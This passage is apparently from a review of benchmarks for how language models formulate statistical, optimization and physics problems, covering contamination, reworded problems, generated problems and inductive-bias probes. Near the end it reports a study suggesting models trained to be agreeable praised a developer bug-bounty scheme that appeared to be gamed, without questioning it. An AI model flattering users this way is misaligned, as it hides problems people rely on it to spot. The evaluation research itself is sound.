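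Maloo argues that a rubric of narrow yes-or-no questions leaves little room for the judge's taste. The judge sees one criterion at a time and is told to accept the right idea in any wording. But the study used only one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and didn't measure its agreement with other graders. Gemini 3 Flash also graded its own responses. The gate magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly rejected 5 percent of the mandatory criteria that responses had met, about 23 percent of the responses that deserved to pass would score zero.

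### Recognizing a statistical problem

Statistical problems are easier to grade because their types have established names. *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a test called StatFormBench. Given an informal goal and some data, a language model must identify the type of statistical problem, then pick the relevant variables and assign each a role. The test distinguishes 20 broad types and 85 detailed ones. Its 1,013 cases come from five statistics textbooks and a library of data science case studies, so models may have seen some of them in training.

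Suppose the clinic wants to know whether a new booking system has shortened waits. Its records give the waiting time, physician and room for each visit, and whether the visit took place before or after the change. The same physicians appear in both periods, so a good analysis compares each physician's average wait before and after. The detailed type of this problem is a paired comparison of means.

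A language model might instead propose comparing two independent groups. It would have the right general idea but the wrong detailed type, and would get no credit for detailed classification. The mistake matters because physicians differ in speed, and those differences could hide the effect of the new system.

Suppose the reference lists the variables waiting time, period and physician, while the language model lists waiting time, period and room. They share two of four distinct variables, so the score is 50 percent if overlap means the shared variables as a proportion of all those listed. The F1 measure used in the physics tests would give the same answer 67 percent, so overlap scores are comparable only when they use the same formula. Neither formula accounts for the variables' roles, so a language model could list the right variables and still try to explain the booking system by the waiting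 times.

The highest scores among 14 language models were 72.0 percent for detailed classification and 63.2 for variable overlap. No language model was consistently best at both, and more elaborate prompts brought small or inconsistent gains. A usable analysis requires getting both parts of the same case right, but the two averages don't show how often a language model did so.

StatFormBench also reveals more about the kind of problem than KWBench does, because a language model that has to name a statistical problem type already knows that the problem is statistical. In the booking example, it wouldn't have to consider whether physicians had changed how they record waiting times because the managers were watching the results.

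*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024), an earlier test, asked for suitable statistical methods, and GPT-4o's best score was 65 percent. When they erred, language models mostly chose methods that didn't apply to the data, whereas people more often confused one kind of statistical task with another. Failing to recognize the kind of problem was therefore more typical of people, at least when the choice was among standard methods.

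### Accepting several analyses

Some earlier researchers avoided relying on a single expert's reading. For the benchmark *BLADE*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 experienced analysts and collected 12 research questions with real data. One question was whether soccer players with darker skin are more likely to receive red cards. Several analysts worked on each question independently, then judged whether one another's decisions were justified. The answer key combines the decisions that passed this review.

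The experts agreed with 80 percent of one another's choices of variables and 75 percent of the ways to calculate them from the data. They agreed with 13 and 27 percent, respectively, of the additional choices GPT-4 suggested. Even trained analysts disputed a fair number of their colleagues' decisions, which is a reason to be wary of a pass/fail check based on a single interpretation of the problem.

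BLADE scores a language model on precision, the share of its decisions that match the key, and coverage, the share of the key that it finds over ten runs. If the key has ten decisions and a language model makes the same two of them in every run, its precision is 100 percent and its coverage is 20 percent. Coverage was below 13 percent for decisions about the statistical model and below 27 percent for decisions about how to calculate the variables. GPT-4o, working as an agent that could explore the data, got the best combined score, 44.8 out of 100.

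The low coverage shows that these 2024 systems kept returning to basic analyses. A researcher who ran one of them ten times and got the same answer could easily mistake that repetition for independent confirmation. Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean the analysis was bad, since any one expert would also find only part of what the whole group found.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the research question and column names may hint at the relevant variables. The red-card question names the outcome and the main explanation, so the language model only has to think of other explanations, such as referees treating physically imposing players differently. A tester could remove this hint by supplying only the data, but the experts might then study different questions, and their analyses would no longer provide a common answer key.

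## Preventing memorized formulations from passing

A memorized formulation still works after a tester changes the numbers in a problem, even though a memorized answer does not. The queueing formula for the clinic is the same whether five or fifty patients arrive per hour, so a language model that has seen it often enough may produce it from the word "queue" alone. Formulation tests are therefore more vulnerable to contamination than calculation tests.

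Recalling a standard formulation isn't always a fault. An experienced analyst planning a courier's route immediately thinks of the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a set and returns to the start. But the analyst then checks whether this courier has to return to the depot. A good test distinguishes language models that check whether a recalled formulation fits the problem from those that only reproduce it.

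Testers have five main defenses, and all of them have gaps.

| Defense | What it rules out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a known problem | Recall prompted by a familiar name or story | The language model sees through the new story, or the rewording changes the problem |
| Generate problems by program | Memorized answers | All problems of one type share a textbook formal model |
| Use problems newer than the training data | Memorized copies of those problems | The problems age, and new ones can resemble old ones |
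| Keep problems private | Training on the test | Outsiders can't check the answer key |
| Change the laws of the world | Reciting the textbook law | The test may measure how well a language model sets aside real physics |

### Rewording a known problem

In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) wrote two new versions each of Sudoku and the first ten problems in CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems. Solving a constraint problem means finding values for a set of variables that satisfy all the stated rules, and some of these problems also have an objective. The first version changes the setting, so that Sudoku, for example, becomes a game of placing queens in nine different costumes on a 9-by-9 board, where queens attack only those in the same costume. The second version keeps the new setting and adds a distraction.

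Pellegrino and Mauro estimated how much GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had memorized by giving them the first half of each original description and asking for the rest. GPT-4 completed four of the 11 descriptions closely enough to suggest that it had been trained on them, Claude 4 completed five, and DeepSeek-R1 completed six. One of DeepSeek-R1's matches may be a coincidence, because the text was generic.

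Each language model then had one attempt to formulate each version in MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems. Pellegrino and Mauro judged the results by hand. They counted a formal model as correct if it clearly addressed the intended problem, even if it expressed some constraints wrongly. The table shows how many of the 11 were correct.

| Version | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
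| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting and distraction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that memorization explains much of the success on the original problems. If so, changing the setting should reduce success most on problems that a language model could complete from memory. This can be checked with their problem-by-problem results, counting each pairing of a language model and a problem as one case.

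| | Original | New setting | New setting and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed from memory (15 cases) | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Not completed (18 cases) | 17 | 13 | 9 |

Each group had four fewer correct answers in the new setting, so this comparison gives little support to the memorization theory. The distractions did reduce correct answers much more on the familiar problems. But eight of the nine successes in the bottom right cell came from problems with explicit mathematical definitions, which seem to have helped the language models ignore the distractions. The completion check is also imperfect, since a language model may have memorized a standard formulation without being able to reproduce CSPLib's wording.

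Rewording doesn't always hide the problem, either. GPT-4 recognized Sudoku in the problem about the queens, and all three language models recognized a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, in a timetable for delivery drones. This is a success at problem recognition, but a model that recognizes a problem can still reproduce its constraints from memory.

### Cars and knapsacks

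The strongest evidence of memorization comes from car sequencing. A factory has to decide the order in which to build cars that need different options, and the workstation for each option can handle only a limited share of the cars. All three language models completed this description from memory and formulated the original problem correctly. When Pellegrino and Mauro replaced the cars with knapsacks and the options with accessories, all three failed. They treated demand as one total instead of a specified number of each type.

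Suppose a customer orders two cars with sunroofs and two without, and the sunroof station can't handle two cars in a row. The correct formal model requires, for each type i,

(number of places in the sequence given to type i) = Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is 2 for both types. Three sequences satisfy it, with the sunroofs in places 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 4. If the formal model has only a total demand of four cars, it allows eight sequences, including one with no sunroofs at all.

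The language models apparently used background knowledge that car orders specify how many of each type to build, but didn't apply it to knapsacks. However, neither description makes this clear. The original says that a number of cars are to be produced and that they aren't identical, while the new one asks for "a certain number of different knapsacks". Someone who had never heard of car sequencing might easily interpret the knapsack version the same way the language models did.

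The new version also never uses the word "schedule", and none of the three language models produced a valid schedule. In a problem about secret shoppers, the rewriting removed some redundant calculations, and again all three models failed. A fair rewording would keep every fact and every hint. To check whether a rewording is fair, a tester could give both versions to people who don't know the original and see whether they find one harder.

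### Does "maximize" change the problem?

Several of the distractions make a problem with no objective sound like an optimization problem. In the Sudoku version, the solver is told to maximize the number of "queens garments" on the board while avoiding attacks. All three language models wrote optimization programs, which Pellegrino and Mauro marked wrong.

But an optimization program can be correct here if the phrase refers to the number of queens. The maximum is then 81, one for each square, and the boards that reach it are exactly the valid Sudoku grids. If the phrase refers to the number of different costumes, the problem changes, because the maximum is nine and nine queens on an otherwise empty board are enough to reach it.

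In another problem, small squares must exactly fill a large one, described as a park in the new setting. The distraction is an instruction to minimize the unused area by covering the whole park. Every valid arrangement leaves no unused area, so this objective doesn't favor any of them. All three language models again lost credit for treating the task as optimization. A checker that compared the best solutions would accept such a formal model if its constraints were right.

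Other distractions introduce something the client seems to want. One problem asks for a timetable of research teams, and the distraction is that the coordinator would like each team to be as interdisciplinary as possible. The language models added a constraint for this and were marked wrong, but a real coordinator would be annoyed if the timetable ignored the request. In a printing problem, the distraction is a warning that misalignment may make some unspecified arrangements infeasible. Claude 4 and GPT-4 invented constraints, while DeepSeek-R1 noted the lack of specifics and added no constraint, which is probably the best response when the model can't ask for details.

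The fall from 22 correct formulations to 10 after the distractions were added is therefore partly due to reasonable readings that were marked wrong. The fall from 30 to 22 after the change of setting is better evidence, but it comes from 11 problems with one attempt each. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that their versions may not all be equivalent or equally difficult. The models tested are also old, and the researchers left out GPT-5 because they couldn't turn off the randomness in its answers. The study is more useful as a guide to designing such tests than as a measure of current systems.

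### Generating problems by program

Chen and colleagues built OPT-Engine to produce as many new optimization problems as a tester wants, at any size. It works in four steps:

1. A program chooses one of ten standard problem types and a size, draws random numbers and computes the optimum.
2. A template turns the numbers into a plain description.
3. A language model moves the description to a new business setting, keeping all the numbers and rules.
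4. A language model and a rule-based checker compare the two descriptions. If they don't match, step 3 runs again.

Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so later language models could train on the problems they used. But a tester can generate new problems for each test, and a language model can't have memorized their answers. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on three of the problem types when it wrote a program for a solver and when it reasoned in text alone.

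| Problem type and method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman, solver | 91.7 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| Traveling salesman, text | 58.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Knapsack, solver | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 |
| Knapsack, text | 89.2 | 78.0 | 45.6 |
| Network flow, solver | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network flow, text | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores with a solver don't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 derived the formal models or recalled them from training. Making a problem larger doesn't rule out recall. The knapsack problem, for example, asks which items to pack within a weight limit, and its formal model is the same few lines for ten items or a thousand. A larger problem can also test data handling instead of formulation. *OR-LLM-Bench*, another set of generated problems, finds that leading language models reliably infer the overall structure but struggle to attach large tables of numbers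 to the right variables.

Chen and colleagues then varied the problems themselves. More difficult wording made little difference to accuracy, which seems to contradict Pellegrino and Mauro. But the most difficult wording of the traveling salesman problem calls it a "canonical TSP instance", which gives away the type of problem by using its standard abbreviation. Adding a constant to the objective also had little effect on accuracy.

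Accuracy fell across the problem types when Chen and colleagues added one or two simple constraints. In the knapsack problem, for example, a hiker must take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and taking item 3 reduces the capacity by 2 kilograms. If xᵢ is 1 when the hiker takes item i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight and C is the original capacity, the new constraints are

x₁ + x₂ = 1 and Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃

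Adding a condition that makes the textbook formulation wrong tests for recitation more directly than giving the problem a new story. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models lean on familiar formulations, which don't include such conditions. These conditions are no harder to write than the rest of the formal model.

The new constraint has to change the answer, however. In a four-city example from the paper, the shortest tour is A–C–B–D–A, at 387.5 kilometers. One of the paper's additions to this type of problem, with its city numbers replaced by letters, forbids the road from A to B and requires exactly one of the roads B–C and C–D. The shortest tour already meets both conditions, so a language model that ignored them would still get the right answer. Closing the road from B to D instead would raise the optimum to 469.6 kilometers, and a model that ignored the closure would get the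 wrong answer. A program that generates problems can easily compute the optimum with and without the new constraint and discard problems where the two are equal.

Modifying existing problems still leaves some risk that a model has seen them before. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues added misleading data to problems from NLP4LP and Mamo, and they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out contamination.

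### Using problems newer than the training data

A language model can't have memorized a problem that was written after its training ended, but a tester who relies on this needs to know when the problem was written and when the training ended. The contest problems in TB-MathModel date from 2023 to 2025, and the leading language models that Wu and colleagues tested on them came out in 2026. The researchers chose recent contests because they consider those problems harder and better at separating systems, not to rule out memorization.

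Wu and colleagues disabled the internet during the test, which prevents a system from looking up a solution but not from recalling one it has already learned. Their task files contain a canary, a marker intended to help developers keep the files out of training data, but it doesn't cover winning papers published elsewhere. Wu and colleagues report no check for prior knowledge, such as asking a system to complete a problem statement.

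Their published scores do allow a rough comparison by contest year, using the average score on each year's six problems.

| Contest year | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| 2024 | 75.1 | 71.3 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 2025 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 56.8 |

The table neither shows contamination nor rules it out. Solutions to the oldest problems have had the most time to spread, so if the scores came mainly from memorization, they might be expected to be highest on those problems. They are not, but each year has only six problems, the problems vary in difficulty, and solutions from all three years could be in the training data.

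The winning paper on the festival dragon is more informative because it contains an error. Twelve language models gave the correct speed, so they evidently weren't copying the paper's answer. A tester who knows of an error in a published solution can check whether a model repeats it, although a model could also make the same mistake independently.

Researchers could get a cleaner test by running the systems on the next contest as soon as its problems come out. Most of the problems collected by Qian and colleagues, which go back to 2000, are far too old for this. A new problem also stops being new once the next generation of language models trains on it. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that constantly replacing problems takes a lot of work and makes progress harder to track, since one year's set may be easier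 than another's. Even a new contest problem may also have a textbook formulation.

A test can pass a software check for contamination and still be contaminated. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests. One model's average score was 47 percent after this training, compared with 38 percent after training without the test questions. They then tried ten detection methods. Given one question the model had seen and one it hadn't, the best method, which needs some knowledge of the training data, identified the seen question 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Further training by reinforcement learning made all the methods less accurate. When the researchers instead added the test questions at the end of training,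 almost all the methods did little better than guessing.

### Keeping problems private

Private problems can stay useful longer if the organization that holds them prevents leaks. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study in which some language models scored up to 13 percent lower on a private set designed to match GSM8K, the public set of grade-school problems. But a tester who sends private questions to a company's language model also gives them to the company, and has to trust the company not to train on them.

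Keeping the test questions secret also doesn't help much if the formal models behind them are public. *FrontierOR*, a benchmark on designing efficient algorithms, has a hidden evaluation suite, but its 180 tasks come from published operations-research papers. A language model may have been trained on those papers even if it wasn't trained on the suite.

The larger drawback of a private test set is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. Because the IndustryOR problems were public, Xiao and colleagues could show that more than half of them were faulty. If the problems had been private, people might still blame the low scores on poor formulation by the language models.

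Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing questions only as the numbers a language model computes internally when it reads them. A language model could then answer the questions, but they argue it could not learn from them. The answers would remain in ordinary text. That may be safe when the answer is a single number, but a formulation test's answer is a formal model, which reveals most of the question.

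### Choosing problems that language models fail

In *Call for Contributions* (June 2026), Dai, den Hertog and colleagues invited operations researchers to help build a new benchmark. They asked for problems that matter in real operations and that the leading language models "struggle to model correctly", and offered co-authorship to people whose problems they accept. The announcement doesn't say whether the problems must be unpublished. The organizers describe the benchmark as open, so later language models could train on it.

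Keeping only the problems that a language model fails should produce a difficult test, but its scores will be biased. Suppose contributors consider 1,000 problems, of which 50 have a faulty answer key. A model formulates 90 percent of the sound problems correctly and never reproduces the key's mistake on the faulty ones. It is marked wrong on 95 sound problems and all 50 faulty ones, and these 145 become the benchmark. The share of problems with a faulty key has risen from 5 percent to more than a third.

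The language model matched the key on 855 of the 1,000 problems, but it scores zero on the benchmark because the benchmark keeps only the other 145. If its failures on the sound problems were random slips, it would get about 86 of the 145 right on a second run. Its score would then rise from 0 to 59 percent even though the model had not improved.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. A second language model, equally good overall but failing on different problems, could score 59 percent on a benchmark where the first scored zero. In practice, language models share many weaknesses, so the gap would usually be smaller.

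The scoring rule could make this worse. Ruihao Zhu, one of the organizers, said in a forum discussion of the call that they plan to compare a submission's best decision and objective value with those of the reference. Irv Lustig, an optimization consultant, objected that a problem can have several equally good decisions and that different formal models may use different variables. He also argued that the right formal model depends on what the owners of the business problem want. If the rule counts a language model's legitimate alternative as a failure, the problem looks like a good candidate for the benchmark.

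The organizers could reduce the bias by using one set of runs to choose problems and another to report scores. They could also have experts review the language models' rejected answers before accepting a problem. To show how often language models fail on ordinary work, they would need to include a random sample of all submitted problems, even those the models solve.

### Changing the laws of the world

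In an invented world, the textbook law gives the wrong answer. Wiemann and colleagues used this idea in DiscoverPhysics, where language models experiment on simulated particles. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026), Dong Zhang gave language models 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and asked them to work out the rules.

Zhang used three worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed and an object stops as soon as the push ends. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value each second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the speed of a spinning top.

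Each language model inferred rules from the observations, stated them precisely, used them to predict new cases, and then reviewed its own work. It did each step in a fresh session, seeing only its earlier answers. To pass, it had to succeed at the first three steps, and in two of the worlds its rules also had to be well organized. The table shows how many of five attempts passed.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
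|---|---|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The most common error was to treat energy as the quantity that decayed. For a spring, energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude (the size of the swing). If the amplitude loses 1 percent a second, a 10-centimeter swing shrinks to 3.7 centimeters after 100 seconds. If the energy loses 1 percent a second instead, the swing shrinks only to about 6 centimeters. An error like this is better evidence of reliance on memorized physics than a low score would be, because it shows which law the language model used.

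The pass rates are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts in the first world, but three failed because its rules were repetitive or poorly organized. If repetition and organization hadn't counted, 9 of the 15 attempts in that world would have passed instead of 6. Zhang also banned words such as "mass" and "gravity", even in a sentence saying the concept doesn't apply. In Aristotle's world, Claude failed one attempt because it predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, when the required answer was that a vacuum can't exist, which everyday observations probably couldn't establish.

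Two language models, Claude and GPT, graded the answers, and a person reviewed their disagreements. The reviewer agreed with GPT in 14 of 17 disputed cases for Aristotle's mechanics, but with Claude in 10 of 12 for the first world. A tester therefore couldn't have used the judges' records in one world to pick the better judge for the other.

Formulating a problem in an altered world also requires ignoring things that are true, which most formulation doesn't. An engineer who kept assuming that energy is conserved would fail in Decay World, even though they would do well in a real job. For business problems, a tester can get much of the benefit by changing a rule instead of a law of nature, as Chen and colleagues did when they added constraints to the knapsack problem.

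### Combining the defenses

A tester could combine these defenses by writing each problem in three versions. The first is the textbook problem under its usual name. The second has the same structure in an unfamiliar setting. The third keeps that setting but adds a condition that makes the textbook formulation wrong. For the clinic, the condition could be that five patients are booked each hour but one in ten doesn't turn up. A language model that applies the memorized queueing formula with five arrivals an hour instead of 4.5 will calculate the share of long waits as 51 percent, when the correct figure is 35 percent.

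A program can then vary the numbers and keep only cases where ignoring the condition changes the answer. People who don't know the textbook problem should check that the first two versions describe the same problem. The tester should choose the problems before seeing how any language model does on them.

Part of the problem set should stay private, and outside experts should audit it under a confidentiality agreement. After each round of testing, the tester can publish all but a few of the problems it used and write new ones. The few it keeps private can appear in every round so that scores are comparable over time.

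The differences between scores on the three versions are more informative than the overall score. If a language model does well on the first version and poorly on the second, it probably depends on the familiar name or story. If it does well on the first two and poorly on the third, it recognizes the structure but doesn't check whether the standard formulation fits. A language model that gets the third version right may still have recalled the queueing formula, but it also changed the arrival rate to fit the problem.

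## What the scores show about understanding

Three of the main studies seem to disagree about whether language models can formulate problems. In the modeling contest study, Liu, Huang and colleagues found them good at identifying and formulating problems but bad at carrying out the solution. Cao and colleagues tested them on competition problems rewritten as stories and attributed about 80 percent of the errors to formulation. Maloo found that language models often failed to recognize the problem in workplace tasks but did competent work when they recognized it.

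### Why the studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different abilities. The language models in the contest study received expert-approved subtasks that included a lot of guidance. For example, one published subtask on radar tracking calls for a model of the target's motion and suggests constant velocity, constant acceleration or random acceleration. It also specifies the output, a sequence of estimated positions and velocities with their uncertainties. The language models in Maloo's study had to work out for themselves what kind of analysis the situation needed.

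The contest study's "formulation" score also leaves out assumptions and the construction of the formal model, where the language models did much worse. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe many of the failures there, such as unclear variables and unchecked assumptions, as poor execution of reasonable ideas, but most people would call them formulation errors. In one of Cao and colleagues' stories, a gear turns once every x seconds, where x is adjustable, and must not exceed six rotations per minute, so x must be at least 10. DeepSeek-R1 missed this constraint. The contest study would probably have counted such an error against model construction, without lowering the high "formulation" score.

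Cao and colleagues' figure of 80 percent also depends on which errors they counted. Suppose a language model fails 50 stories and also can't solve the bare versions of 30 of them. Only the other 20 failures count, and if 16 of those are formulation errors, the share is 80 percent. If the 30 excluded failures were all solving errors, formulation errors would make up only 16 of the 50 failures, or 32 percent.

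Differences in grading and tools widen the gap. A contest report that met four of five equally weighted criteria would score 8 out of 10, while a workplace response that met four of the five mandatory criteria would score zero. Maloo gave every language model a code interpreter, whereas many contest reports lost marks for having no usable code. Differences between the language models are a less likely explanation, at least for the contrast in recognition, because Maloo mostly tested newer systems than Liu, Huang and colleagues did.

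Liu, Huang and colleagues could find out how much the subtasks matter by running the same language models without them.

### Why a language model fails

Suppose a language model overlooks the clinic's missed appointments and puts five arrivals an hour into the queueing formula instead of 4.5. The error has at least three possible explanations.

A language model that scores well may have retrieved a familiar template, even if it hasn't seen the particular problem before. It may have learned to fill in the formula without learning when the formula applies. That would explain how a language model can solve hard textbook problems and then miss an easy condition that the textbook doesn't include.

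A model that fails a problem may have the ability to formulate it but apply that ability unreliably, as human experts do when they overlook something they understand. For example, Zhao and colleagues' SAGE solved many more OptMATH problems with 16 attempts than with one. Some of the extra successes could be lucky matches, but luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

A language model that fails a task might have succeeded if someone had asked differently. Maloo suggests that training rewards language models for being agreeable, so they carry out requests without questioning them. In one workplace task, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found has risen by 316 percent. In 67 percent of cases, the developer who found the bug had also written the code, so the company may be paying people to create bugs. Every language model tested praised the program's success.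 The same models might have given a better answer if asked whether anyone was gaming the program.

The explanations predict different results when a tester changes the problem.

| Explanation | Same problem in new words | Changed data | A hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar template | Scores fall when familiar cues disappear | New numbers do little harm, but a new condition does a lot | Naming the problem type brings back the template, not the new condition |
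| Unreliable ability | Results vary about as much between runs as between wordings | Errors are scattered | Helps somewhat, as a reminder |
| Wrong question | Scores depend on how clearly the words convey what the client needs | Little effect | Even a general hint helps a lot |

Rewording the problems lowers scores, but more than one explanation fits this result. The template explanation also predicts that scores will fall most on problems the language model has memorized, and Pellegrino and Mauro's results with new settings don't show this pattern.

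Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3 language models on Math-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, before and after training them on a mixture of bare problems and stories. One version of the set changes only details such as the numbers, and the other changes the underlying mathematics. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64 to 88 percent on the first version and from 44 to 76 percent on the second. The scores on the second version may be lower simply because its problems are harder for anyone. Chen and colleagues' finding that even simple added constraints lowered accuracy is better evidence that models struggle when a problem changes.

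Hints have had mixed effects. In tests by Ahn and colleagues, language models found flaws in questions much more often when asked whether there was a problem. This favors the "wrong question" explanation, though the tests couldn't detect false alarms. In *EnigmaForge*, newer language models gained less than older ones from being told the question. In a test of abstract patterns, hints brought no significant average gain.

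Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. GPT-5.4 passed 21 percent of Maloo's tasks, but only 13 percent at its "xHigh" setting, which makes it reason for longer. This suggests that its failures weren't mostly careless slips, since more reasoning should have caught some of those.

No single explanation fits all these results, so the failures probably have different causes. A tester could often tell the causes apart by running each version of a problem 20 times. If a language model never accounts for the missed appointments in 20 neutral runs but does in 18 of 20 after a general warning to check the assumptions, the wording of the question was probably the problem. If it succeeds in nine of the neutral runs, it has the ability but is unreliable. If it always solves the textbook version and never the modified one, even with the warning, the template explanation is the most likely.

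### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system can also succeed without the understanding its success suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this using planets. Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would go. Newton's law of gravity predicts the same orbits but also applies to tides and cannonballs.

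The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The training data contained coordinates and no text. The model's predictions were excellent, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

They then tested whether the transformer could use what it had learned for a different task. According to Newton, the force between a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂, at a distance r, is

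F = G · m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The researchers trained the transformer further on the true force at 1 percent of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points badly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, F is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so the distance between the star and the planet makes no difference.

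A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The transformer apparently hadn't organized what it learned around those quantities. But the strange formulas may not be laws it uses, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law.

### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to infer when a few examples fit more than one. Vafa and colleagues developed a way to measure it. In a simple example, a walker moves along a line of five positions. The network reads a series of moves (left, right or stay), and the state it should track is the walker's current position.

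The probe works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on 100 series of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Have the network predict labels for new series.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that tracks position should give the same label to any two series that end in the same place. For different places, its labels should differ about as often as the random labels do. The two measures are

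R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For the orbits, where the state is a set of continuous quantities, a more general version of the probe also showed that the transformer's predictions depended little on Newton's quantities.

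The transformer and the LSTM did equally well on an ordinary test, because both always gave the highest probability to a legal move. The test is weak because staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always chose "stay" would score 100 percent without tracking the walker's position.

Tests with the board game Othello gave a similar result. The networks' top choices were almost always legal moves, but when the researchers trained a network to report the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had learned enough of the board to do what its training rewarded. Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained this way first could tell which color had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without that training. So a low score on the probe doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing it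 can reuse.

### Would larger systems do better?

The orbit transformer had 109 million parameters. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter article, objects that the largest language models are about 10,000 times larger and might succeed where it failed. Those models were also trained on text about Newton. The main experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law, but it is weak evidence about whether a current language model understands gravity. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said the team was asking only whether AI systems had so far made the leap from prediction to the underlying law, not whether they could.

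Vafa and colleagues did run a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the language models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. (The newsletter reports that these systems predicted the trajectories accurately, but the prompt gave them the trajectories.)

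However, the prompt labeled the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention forces. In the published example, the planet is 27.0 units from the sun at the start and 25.6 at the end. The force would be about 11 percent stronger at the end under Newton's law, and about 5 percent stronger if it were proportional to 1/r. The language models had to recognize the law from small differences like these in ten numbers. The test therefore partly measured whether they could recognize the problem, and no version of it included a hint.

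The design of the main experiment may also have contributed to the transformer's failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The transformer therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

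Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates. When a transformer could see the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could see only the last two, it was the force they could read almost perfectly. The transformers that saw more positions predicted better, so training for prediction alone can favor Kepler's approach over Newton's.

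Their solution depends on the simplification that every star in their simulation has the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, so two positions aren't enough to determine the next one, because a heavier star bends the path more. Also, being able to read the force from a transformer's internal state doesn't show that the transformer would use it in a new task, which is what the inductive-bias probe tests.

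In a talk at the University of Waterloo in March, *Testing AI's Implicit World Models*, Vafa (2026) presented three definitions of what it means for an AI system to have learned the structure of a domain, with examples from medical diagnosis to Newtonian mechanics. The talk's abstract gives no new orbit results for larger systems. Wiemann and colleagues' simulated worlds are better evidence about recent language models. In those worlds, GPT-5.5 often predicted motion accurately without explaining it satisfactorily, so the gap between prediction and explanation isn't limited to small transformers.

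### What a correct answer shows

This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A short exam can work for people because they tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. A student who can explain why waits grow sharply near full capacity can usually also work out what happens if the clinic hires another physician. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such exams are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If they don't, a tester can't infer from a model's correct explanation that it can also work out the effect of another physician, and has to test both.

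Suppose a language model turns 20 complete descriptions of clinics into correct optimization programs. A tester can conclude that it usually translates such descriptions correctly. It could still fail on one in seven, because a model with that failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right. The result also doesn't show whether the model would have chosen an optimization program without being told to.

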